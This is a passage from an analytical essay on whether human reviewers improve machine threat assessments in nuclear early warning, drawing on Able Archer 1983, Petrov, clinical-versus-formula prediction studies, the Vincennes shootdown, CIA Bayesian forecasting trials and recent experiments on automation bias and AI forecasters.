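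On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read a report based on intercepted Soviet communications. Three days earlier, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading weapons they had never carried before, and so were preparing for war.

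Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the real readiness of American forces. Perroots said they would watch the situation carefully, but there was not enough evidence to justify raising it.

Perroots learned much more later. A report of 2 December described a similar alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units facing central Europe had also secretly stopped flying. Nobody noticed for a week, because first the weekend and then the holiday for the Russian Revolution seemed to explain the quiet. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known all this on 5 November.

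The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". They had received no guidance about how Soviet thinking might have changed. The board also called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". "Instinct" slightly understates his reasoning, since he had a hypothesis about the cause of the alert that seems to have been correct. But "ill-informed" is fair, and his restraint depended partly on what he did not know.

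Restraint was still the better choice on the evidence he had. His bases were already simulating the preparation of combat aircraft as part of the exercise, and a real alert at the same time would have given Soviet observers good reason to think the exercise was a cover. Two senior CIA officials, replying to his memo, accepted that another officer in his position might recommend such an alert, with serious consequences, if Washington did not provide better warning.

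Perroots's case is weaker evidence than Petrov's for having a human check machine warnings, because Perroots received no computer warning of an attack. Analysts brought him an accurate report of a Soviet alert, and he had to decide what it meant and whether to respond. The formal American warning system failed in the opposite way from Oko, by registering almost nothing.

### How dangerous Able Archer was

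Historians disagree about whether the exercise nearly led to war. The National Security Archive (2018) argues from Soviet documents that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983 "to varying degrees". In February 1984 a Soviet military journal wrote that NATO's exercises the previous year had been difficult to distinguish from real preparations for aggression.

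Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the danger of war that year is a legend. The East German defence minister told his country's leader that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, would unfold as it had in earlier years, and the East German military already knew most of the script. The Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in little more than a page. A general on the Soviet General Staff said the Soviets listened to the hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. RYaN, the KGB's search for signs of an attack, was still unfinished.

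Miles makes a strong case about what Soviet leaders believed, but he is less fair to Perroots. He quotes Perroots's remark that Soviet interest "seemed nothing out of the ordinary" as a simple explanation of the alert, but in the memo the remark is about the days before the exercise. Perroots thought the two reports of alerts together made "a much more ominous picture". Miles also argues that raising the readiness of only some air units made little sense if Moscow expected a nuclear war. But a cautious government that wanted to be ready without provoking anyone could have done the same.

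Both sides cite the same witness, General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. In another interview, summarized by the History News Network, Yesin says that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" but that he never came close to launching. The statements are compatible, since an army can take precautions against an attack it does not expect.

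Most likely, the Soviet leaders did not think an attack had begun, but some of their air units made real preparations in case one did. If so, the exercise was dangerous mainly because of what might have followed an American counter-alert, which nobody knows. More documents might help, but access has recently become worse. The State Department published Perroots's memo in an official history in 2021 and has since removed it.

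### When to trust a gut feeling

Petrov told the Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when a feeling like this deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had studied experts who were confident and wrong. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

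Nuclear attack meets neither condition. With no attack to learn from, nobody can know which cues precede one. Officers practise in exercises, but their feedback comes from whoever wrote the scenario, so they learn how their own side imagines an attack. Dismissing real alarms has been right every time, so the outcomes can't distinguish an officer with excellent judgement from one who dismisses every alarm without looking at it.

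Petrov could have learned to judge his own equipment, because software faults recur and an engineer who changes a program can soon see whether the change worked. TIME reports that he had helped to design and install the facility. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a person has real skill in one part of a job and none in another. Petrov's feeling that the alert was too clean therefore deserved more trust than his feeling about what the Americans would do.

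Even Petrov's knowledge of the equipment had limits. The system was less than a year old, and Forden suggests that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields may never have lined up this way since it began operating. Petrov could not have recognised the cause of the alarm. At most, he recognised that the system was not behaving as he expected. His estimate of 50-50 suggests that he did not treat this as proof of a false alarm.

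Perroots worked in a more regular environment. NATO held the exercise every year, the Soviets listened to it, and nothing happened afterwards. His first thought, that the alert was a reaction to the exercise, fits this experience. But PFIAB considered the Soviet response in 1983 unprecedented, so he was relying on a pattern that did not hold that year.

Petrov believed that the others on his team would have reported an attack. He said they were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he alone had a civilian education. Nobody can test this, and he may have underestimated them. But if he was right, the human check worked because he was filling in for a sick colleague. A rule that requires a human check has to work even when the person on duty is not an engineer who has spent weeks repairing the computer.

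### What near misses leave out

The fact that every known false alarm of a nuclear attack ended without nuclear war does not show how reliable human judgement is. An alarm that had led to war would not appear on a list of near misses, and there might be no survivors to record it. The list would contain only alarms that ended without war whether people stopped nearly all mistaken launches or only half of them.

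The absence of a nuclear war started by a false alarm is only weak evidence that officers' judgement is reliable. Suppose there were ten serious alarms and each time a launch depended on one officer. If officers made the wrong decision one time in ten, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten. Ten good outcomes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten, which would be intolerable.

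The decision to launch has also rarely depended on one officer. If later safeguards stop 99 out of 100 mistakes, officers who misjudged every alarm would still have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten false alarms without a launch. If Podvig's account of the Soviet chain of command is right, the fact that no war followed is therefore very weak evidence about Petrov's judgement.

The people involved often had help from another machine, too. Forden points out that satellites showed no massive attack in the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995, and that the satellite system was at fault only in Petrov's case. None of the alarms was real, so the record contains no evidence of how often officers who are good at dismissing false alarms would also dismiss a real attack.

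Secrecy probably makes the known cases look even better. Petrov's case stayed secret for about ten years even though he was right. If an officer ever confirmed a false attack and a superior overruled him, neither had much reason to make it public.

Failures of human judgement are easier to find where a mistake does not end in nuclear war. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers were tracking an American reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean airliner strayed off course and crossed its path. According to Chatham House, the controllers lost the reconnaissance plane on radar and picked up the airliner. The fighter pilot they sent reported flashing lights, but they did not reconsider. They ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on the airliner died.

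## When human judgement does worse than a formula

A reviewer who can correct a machine's assessment can also make a correct one wrong. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This is a problem for proposals to have people screen threat assessments, because the experts in those studies had a similar job, predicting what would happen from a mixed set of facts about one case.

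### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. For each one, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for every prisoner.

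The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. He counted one as a win for the experts, but its statistics were faulty and it should have been a tie. The formula did as well or better in all the others.

The experts often had more information than the formula and still didn't predict more accurately. In a study from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, as well as personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

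Grove and several colleagues later gathered 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job training and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, about equal to the experts in 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap such as 60 per cent correct against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. The experts' experience and training made almost no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which experts did better, but the eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common.

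Nearly half of the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl think should count for the formula because it is cheaper. That is reasonable when choosing between a person and a formula, but less so for a screen, which uses both. If a person and a formula are equally accurate but make different mistakes, they can correct each other, as a radar can correct a satellite. A human check can therefore be useful even after a tie, as long as the mistakes do differ and there is a sensible rule for handling disagreements.

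### Why rough weights do well

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict better than experts even if its weights aren't carefully chosen. In the data he examined, formulas that gave every factor equal weight did better than the experts. Formulas with random weights also did better on average, provided that each factor counted in the right direction.

Different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose the best weights for three factors are 3, 2 and 1, and every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5. Weighting the factors equally gives totals that have a correlation of 0.98 with those from the best weights. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but poor at combining them. An expert may also judge the same case differently on different days, while a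 formula gives the same answer each time.

Dawes mostly studied how well formulas rank cases, for example which students would do better than others. Rough weights are good enough for ranking, but not for estimating the probability of an attack or setting a warning threshold, and nobody can do either properly without past cases whose outcomes are known. His results are therefore consistent with the example of a weighted-indicator model with weights from an old war, where modest errors in the weights can change the estimated chance of an attack more than a hundredfold.

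Dawes's result also requires that the factors help predict the outcome. Grove and Meehl note this exception when they describe a 30-factor scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale's author had chosen the weights by judgement, and Grove and Meehl say the weights hardly mattered unless some of the factors should not have been included. The KGB's model may well have included such factors, since nobody had shown that a larger American economy made an attack more likely.

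### The broken leg

Meehl described an exception in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but we should abandon the 90 per cent estimate because this one makes it almost certain that he won't go.

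Norway's notice of its research rocket in 1995 would have been a fact of this kind for any radar officer who had read it.

Dawes, Meehl and David Faust reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so they spoil more right answers than they fix wrong ones. In one study they described, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain damage was right in 83 per cent of cases, while experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent. When the clinicians could also see the formula's result, they were right in 75 per cent, which was still worse than if they had copied it.

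A reviewer can catch most of a formula's errors and still leave the results less accurate. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer overrules it in 20. If he corrects 7 of its 10 errors, he also turns 13 right answers into wrong ones, and the number of right answers falls from 90 to 84. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer helps only when he is right in more than half of the cases he overrules.

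An officer who dismisses every missile-attack alarm on ordinary days will pass this test easily, but so would a program that accounted for the base rate. The officer improves on such a program only if he can tell which alarms to dismiss.

### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters also used the airport, and the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. In the last minutes, men in the ship's combat information centre reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

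The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked properly and suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a large part. The crew were expecting an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

This is nearly the reverse of Petrov's case. He rightly doubted a false machine report, while the crew of the Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending when their system correctly showed it climbing. An aircraft diving at a ship is much better evidence of an attack than one that is climbing, so the mistake removed one of the captain's main reasons not to fire.

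The designers were partly to blame, because the display gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. A program that subtracted each reading from the next would have given the right answer every time. The incident is evidence that people under pressure can misread even a simple fact, and that the rest of the team may then rely on the misreading. It is not an example of people overruling a correct machine judgement, because no part of the system had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner.

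### The American estimates of 1984

American estimates of Soviet fear went wrong in 1984, and lack of time cannot explain why. In May, six months after Able Archer, the intelligence agencies first considered in a joint estimate whether Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. The agencies believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not, and that Soviet talk of war was propaganda.

The agencies' main evidence that Soviet leaders felt safe was that the Soviet Union had not put all its forces on alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) pointed out that the United States had not seen such an alert since the Second World War. If the Soviet Union hadn't ordered one in any of the crises since then, the lack of one in 1984 was weak evidence that its leaders felt safe. The agencies had also treated units they had no information about as if they had not raised their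 readiness.

The analysts admitted that they lacked adequate information about the leaders' state of mind and had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets saw recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, they called it "conceivable" that the propaganda reflected a real fear of attack, but a reader who stopped at the key judgements would have missed this.

In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a different view, which came from Casey's warning staff. They listed signs that the Soviet Union was preparing for war over a longer period. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, tractor factories were switching to tanks, and conscripts were serving longer. Casey argued that these measures required too much sacrifice to be mere bluster. A government that is only bluffing is less likely to take such measures, so in Bayesian terms they have a higher likelihood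 ratio than a speech does.

Reagan found the list "really scary". Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, was less convinced. He found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea of such a strike was preposterous. This is a good example of a false broken leg. What McFarlane knew about American intentions seemed to settle the matter, but the question was what Soviet leaders believed.

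The August estimate repeated the May conclusion almost word for word. Its drafters were confident that they would detect preparations for a major war. They also acknowledged that American methods were meant to give at most one or two months' warning and were less reliable for slower economic preparations, which were among the signs on Casey's list. They explained nearly all the unusual military activity as routine. For example, they attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft too categorical. Under the procedures, he couldn't comment in the estimate itself, so he sent the drafter a memorandum, but it had no effect.

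PFIAB thought such certainty was unjustified and found that the analysts had protected a strong interpretation by "explaining away facts inconsistent with it". But it is less clear that the analysts were wrong about Soviet beliefs. The board admitted that some of its own confidence came from information that arrived after 1984, and the East European documents that Miles cites suggest that many Warsaw Pact officials did not expect an imminent attack. The estimates may have been roughly right about Soviet beliefs but much too confident. If a machine had reported in 1984 that the Soviet fear was real, these analysts would probably have overruled it just as confidently.

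A formula can prevent the mistake of explaining facts away one at a time. Suppose there are ten unusual events, each 1.5 times as likely if Soviet leaders really feared an attack as if they did not. An analyst can reasonably call each one inconclusive, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 58, which raises a 5 per cent chance that the fear was real to 75 per cent. The events of 1984 were not independent, since a single propaganda campaign or exercise could account for several of them. Their combined effect would therefore have been smaller, but an analyst would still have to consider them together to estimate it.

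### The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule

The CIA had already tried having a computer, rather than its analysts, combine the evidence. Zlotnick, who had worked on the CIA's research as an analyst, described the method in 1970 in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst judged only the likelihood ratio. The computer kept the current odds and multiplied them by that ratio.

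Some psychologists had found that people judge single items of evidence better than a whole body of it, so the method had analysts judge single items. Analysts also didn't have to keep restating a conclusion, which gave them less reason to defend what they had said before. The agencies could have used the method in August 1984.

In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes a trial that began after some intelligence officers warned in August 1969 that the Soviet Union might soon attack China's nuclear facilities. Six senior CIA analysts each estimated the probability of an attack in September, and their answers ran from 20 to 85 per cent. Every week they listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet Union not calling up reservists. Each analyst then judged how probable every event on the combined list was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. A formula used these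 judgements to update that analyst's first estimate, and the analyst also gave a new estimate by intuition.

No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the formula had given a lower probability than intuition throughout the month, so it was closer to the truth. This is weak support for the formula, because any method that produces low numbers looks good when nothing happens. Someone who had answered "zero" every week would have been more accurate than all of them. Fisk did not claim that the method forecast better in general.

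He thought the trial was valuable mainly as a record. Before it, analysts who disagreed accused each other of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check. The record showed that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had seen it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method in regular reports. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series from 1974 to 1976, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and the Arab states. In one of his examples, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning an attack on Syria. The Israeli finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst considers this statement 99 per cent likely if an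 attack is coming and 80 per cent likely if not, so the chance of an attack rises only to 12 per cent.

The reports correctly predicted that the wars would not happen, and the calculated figures moved towards that answer earlier than the analysts' intuition did. This unsettled most of the analysts at first, but they later agreed with the result. Schweitzer acknowledged that until a war broke out during one of these exercises, it would be hard to know whether the method could predict one. The reports were also at least three days old when they reached their readers, which made the process too slow for a crisis. A few analysts adjusted their scores to get the answer they wanted, but this nearly stopped when the office took analysts' names off the calculated charts and gave them a separate chart for their personal hunches.

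The formula could only correct how analysts combined the evidence. They still had to judge each item, and their existing beliefs affected those judgements too. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would doubt the refugees, so their reports would hardly change the odds. Zlotnick also noticed that "no attack" can be interpreted to fit almost any evidence. An analyst who decides that a large country is only putting heavy pressure on its neighbour will consider troop movements to the border about as likely without an invasion as with one. In 1984, analysts could likewise explain nearly every alarming Soviet statement as propaganda.

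### AI forecasters

The formulas in the older studies could use only the few facts someone had entered. AI forecasting programs can read the news and answer questions on almost any subject, and the best now do about as well as very good human forecasters.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

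The best people still have a small edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every AI program, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of program also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so its comparison with current AI is indirect. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark relies on standard data series and public prediction markets, with questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment takes its own topics from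 decision makers. It sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because skill at questions with plenty of public data may not carry over to judging what a secretive government intends.

Even so, it would now be hard to justify human review of machine assessments on the grounds that machines can't handle open-ended political questions. An ordinary analyst reviewing the assessment, without a professional forecaster's record, may well be a weaker judge than the machine.

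### No attacks to learn from

The obvious objection is that all these comparisons used many similar questions with known answers. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, and Metaculus scores hundreds of forecasts. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can find out which factors precede one, check whether each factor makes an attack more or less likely, or choose a threshold. Nobody can identify the ten best AI programs for predicting nuclear attack either, and Wilson's results show that this choice matters a great deal.

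Zlotnick saw this problem even for ordinary wars. In most weeks the status quo continues, so a method that always predicts no change will look excellent. The useful tests are the events that surprise an agency, and researchers can't choose those in advance because the agency would then be expecting them.

The fact that formulas predict parole outcomes better than people do doesn't show that they would be better at nuclear warning, because nobody has tested them on a real nuclear attack. Human reviewers haven't been tested on one either, since the near misses of 1983 and other years include no real attack. Anyone who rejects the formula for this reason has the same reason to distrust the reviewer's experience.

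Some of the evidence against human judgement also stands despite this reply, because it doesn't depend on knowing when attacks happen. Six analysts in one agency gave probabilities from 20 to 85 per cent for the same event, so they could not all have been well informed about it. The crew of the Vincennes got the direction of an aircraft wrong. A program may be badly mistaken about an enemy, but it will give the same answer to the same data unless someone has designed it to vary.

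The reply is also weaker for the parts of warning that happen often. Sensors fail, countries launch rockets and armies hold exercises every year, so people and programs can both be scored on how well they judge whether a radar track is debris or whether a troop movement will turn out to be an exercise. A reviewer needs a strong reason to overrule a program that has done better than people on hundreds of such cases.

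A specific fact can be such a reason. If an officer says that Norway announced this rocket last month, his colleagues can check the notice in a minute, and it doesn't matter how good his past judgements were. If he says only that the alarm feels wrong, they have to rely on his record, and he has no record of judging nuclear attacks.

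## Whether a reviewer stays independent of the machine

Even a reviewer with good judgement adds little if he has let the machine's answer shape his own. He is independent if his errors do not follow the machine's, so that a false report of an attack makes him no more likely to believe in one. An independent reviewer will still agree with the machine most of the time if both are usually right. A reviewer who contradicted it every time would not be independent, because its answer would determine his.

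Suppose a reviewer working alone recognises 90 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 10 per cent of harmless situations for attacks. If he judges an alarm independently, his confirmation has a likelihood ratio of nine. If he repeats the machine's answer in half of all cases, he confirms 95 per cent of real alarms but also 55 per cent of false ones, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

| Reviewer | Confirms real alarms | Confirms false alarms | Likelihood ratio of a confirmation |
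|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Independent, with poorer information | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Repeats the machine half the time | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| Always repeats the machine | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A reviewer who repeats the machine's assessment half the time rejects an alarm only when he judges for himself, so his rejections are as informative as they would be if he always did. But he makes half as many, so he stops 45 per cent of false alarms instead of 90 per cent. An independent reviewer with poorer information would stop 75 per cent, though he would also dismiss a quarter of the real attacks.

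### How reviewers lose their independence

A reviewer who has only the machine's data will inherit any fault in it, and may not notice. If a program picks 20 reports out of 1,000 to summarize, an analyst who reads the summary carefully still doesn't know what the program left out.

Seeing the machine's answer first also makes a reviewer less independent, even when the reviewer has other data. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), which covers safety reviews of nuclear plants, describes "hypothesis narrowing", where people search less widely for other explanations once an automated system has framed the likely problem.

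Hiding the machine's answer from the reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer and the machine's builders share the same beliefs about the enemy. A KGB officer who thought that American superiority would lead to an attack would have agreed with VRYAN without ever seeing its score. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, ran a simulated nuclear crisis for military advisers, behavioural scientists and others. According to Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, many participants already assumed before the simulation began that any conciliatory signal from the adversary would be a trick.

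Penalties for dissent work differently, because they can change what a reviewer reports without changing what he believes. KGB officers in London sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe. Milder pressure may have the same effect. Participants in the simulation told Pogrebna and Paul that there was a social penalty for objecting once a group had reached a provisional consensus.

### Automation bias

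Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. It takes the form of errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

Stein collects evidence of commission errors from several professions. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, though they had said they would never do so. Junior doctors read 57 per cent of heart traces correctly, but only 48 per cent when researchers had rigged the software to give wrong readings. In a study of diagnoses, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, but they make both kinds of error.

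The best-known military cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A later analysis, which Stein cites, attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, and traced that trust to training and organisational culture, not only to individual crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

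Reliable machines can make reviewers less independent. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who checks it thoroughly will find nothing wrong in 19 cases out of 20, and may stop checking before an error appears. Early warning is unusual because its alarms are nearly always false. Officers learn to distrust alarms and trust silence, so automation bias would more likely lead them to miss an attack than to believe in a false one. If they worked with written AI assessments that were usually right, they would instead learn to trust them, including any warning of an attack.

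A screen that begins only when the machine gives a warning cannot catch threats the machine misses. To catch those, someone would also have to regularly check cases where the machine found nothing.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

One experiment put people in a position much like Petrov's, with an AI system reporting a likely nuclear attack while the other evidence did not suggest one. The experiment comes from an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*.

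The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had manipulated the assessments, and told participants that the model used the same 25 indicators they could see.

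After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcomes all four times. For the other, it failed once by giving a risk estimate that was clearly too high for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended striking first.

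| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

People with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the risk, while those who had seen it fail were not significantly swayed.

The 31.4 per cent were not necessarily irrational. The AI had no information that the participants lacked, but it might have interpreted the indicators better than they could in under two minutes, and it had a perfect record. However, that record covered only four cases, and a program that was right half the time would get four in a row right one time in 16. Even someone who fully believed the 67 per cent had a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war with a country that was not going to attack.

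The experiment was small. The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the main result probably rests on 11 launches against 3. With so few, the true difference in launch rates between having a reliable AI and having none could be from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had a military affiliation. The experiment also tested only one crisis.

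No group received the same advice from a human expert, either. Tao acknowledges that a credible person might have swayed people equally, in which case the result would show deference to advice rather than automation bias. Copying an adviser is equally bad for a reviewer's independence whether the adviser is a program or a person, but the distinction affects the remedy. If people defer equally to both, replacing the program with a person wouldn't help.

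Real officers might do better, since the stakes would make them more careful. They might also do worse, because they would be under more stress and might have seen the system work well for years instead of in four cases.

### Cadets, soldiers and the public

Larger experiments have included advice from humans. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

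Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and training, they were most likely to switch for a human, but when it was supposedly still in testing, they were more likely to switch for an AI. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser.

People who were moderately familiar with AI switched after its advice 29 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent of the time for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Knowing a little about AI therefore seemed to be worse than knowing nothing, although switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

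Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed it, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

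This is encouraging, but it's less clear that military training was the cause. The public had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also less well calibrated than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues count in the cadets' favour. But the label didn't predict accuracy in this experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random.

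Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to trust a program even when it deserves trust. The rate is probably greatly overstated, because the cadets' trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, and 236 people would have had only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total.

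There is better evidence of aversion from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he and his colleagues found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

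Aversion to the machine isn't independence either, though it may sound reassuring in nuclear warning, where the greatest fear is that someone will act on a false alarm. A reviewer who discounts whatever comes from a program will also discount a correct warning, for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found neither bias nor aversion. They showed 81 officer cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that looked like the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. With so few people, the experiment could have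 missed a modest effect.

These experiments have weakened the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But in most of them, people could look at what they were judging, as when a cadet had to tell whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera. A warning officer cannot look at a missile field in Montana, and nobody can look at an adversary's intentions. Tao's participants had to weigh 25 indicators in less than two minutes, which is closer to the real job, and many of them did defer to the AI. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched more often in the harder rounds. People probably defer most when they find the evidence hard to judge, which is when a government would most want a second opinion.

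Participants in the European Leadership Network's simulation reported that they tended to accept the AI's output when it matched what the group already thought and to set it aside when it didn't. These are impressions from a workshop, not measurements. If the pattern is common, though, a reviewer with a false belief about the enemy will take machine assessments that contain the same error as confirmation, and will object mainly to assessments that are correct.

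### When people and programs do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

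Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

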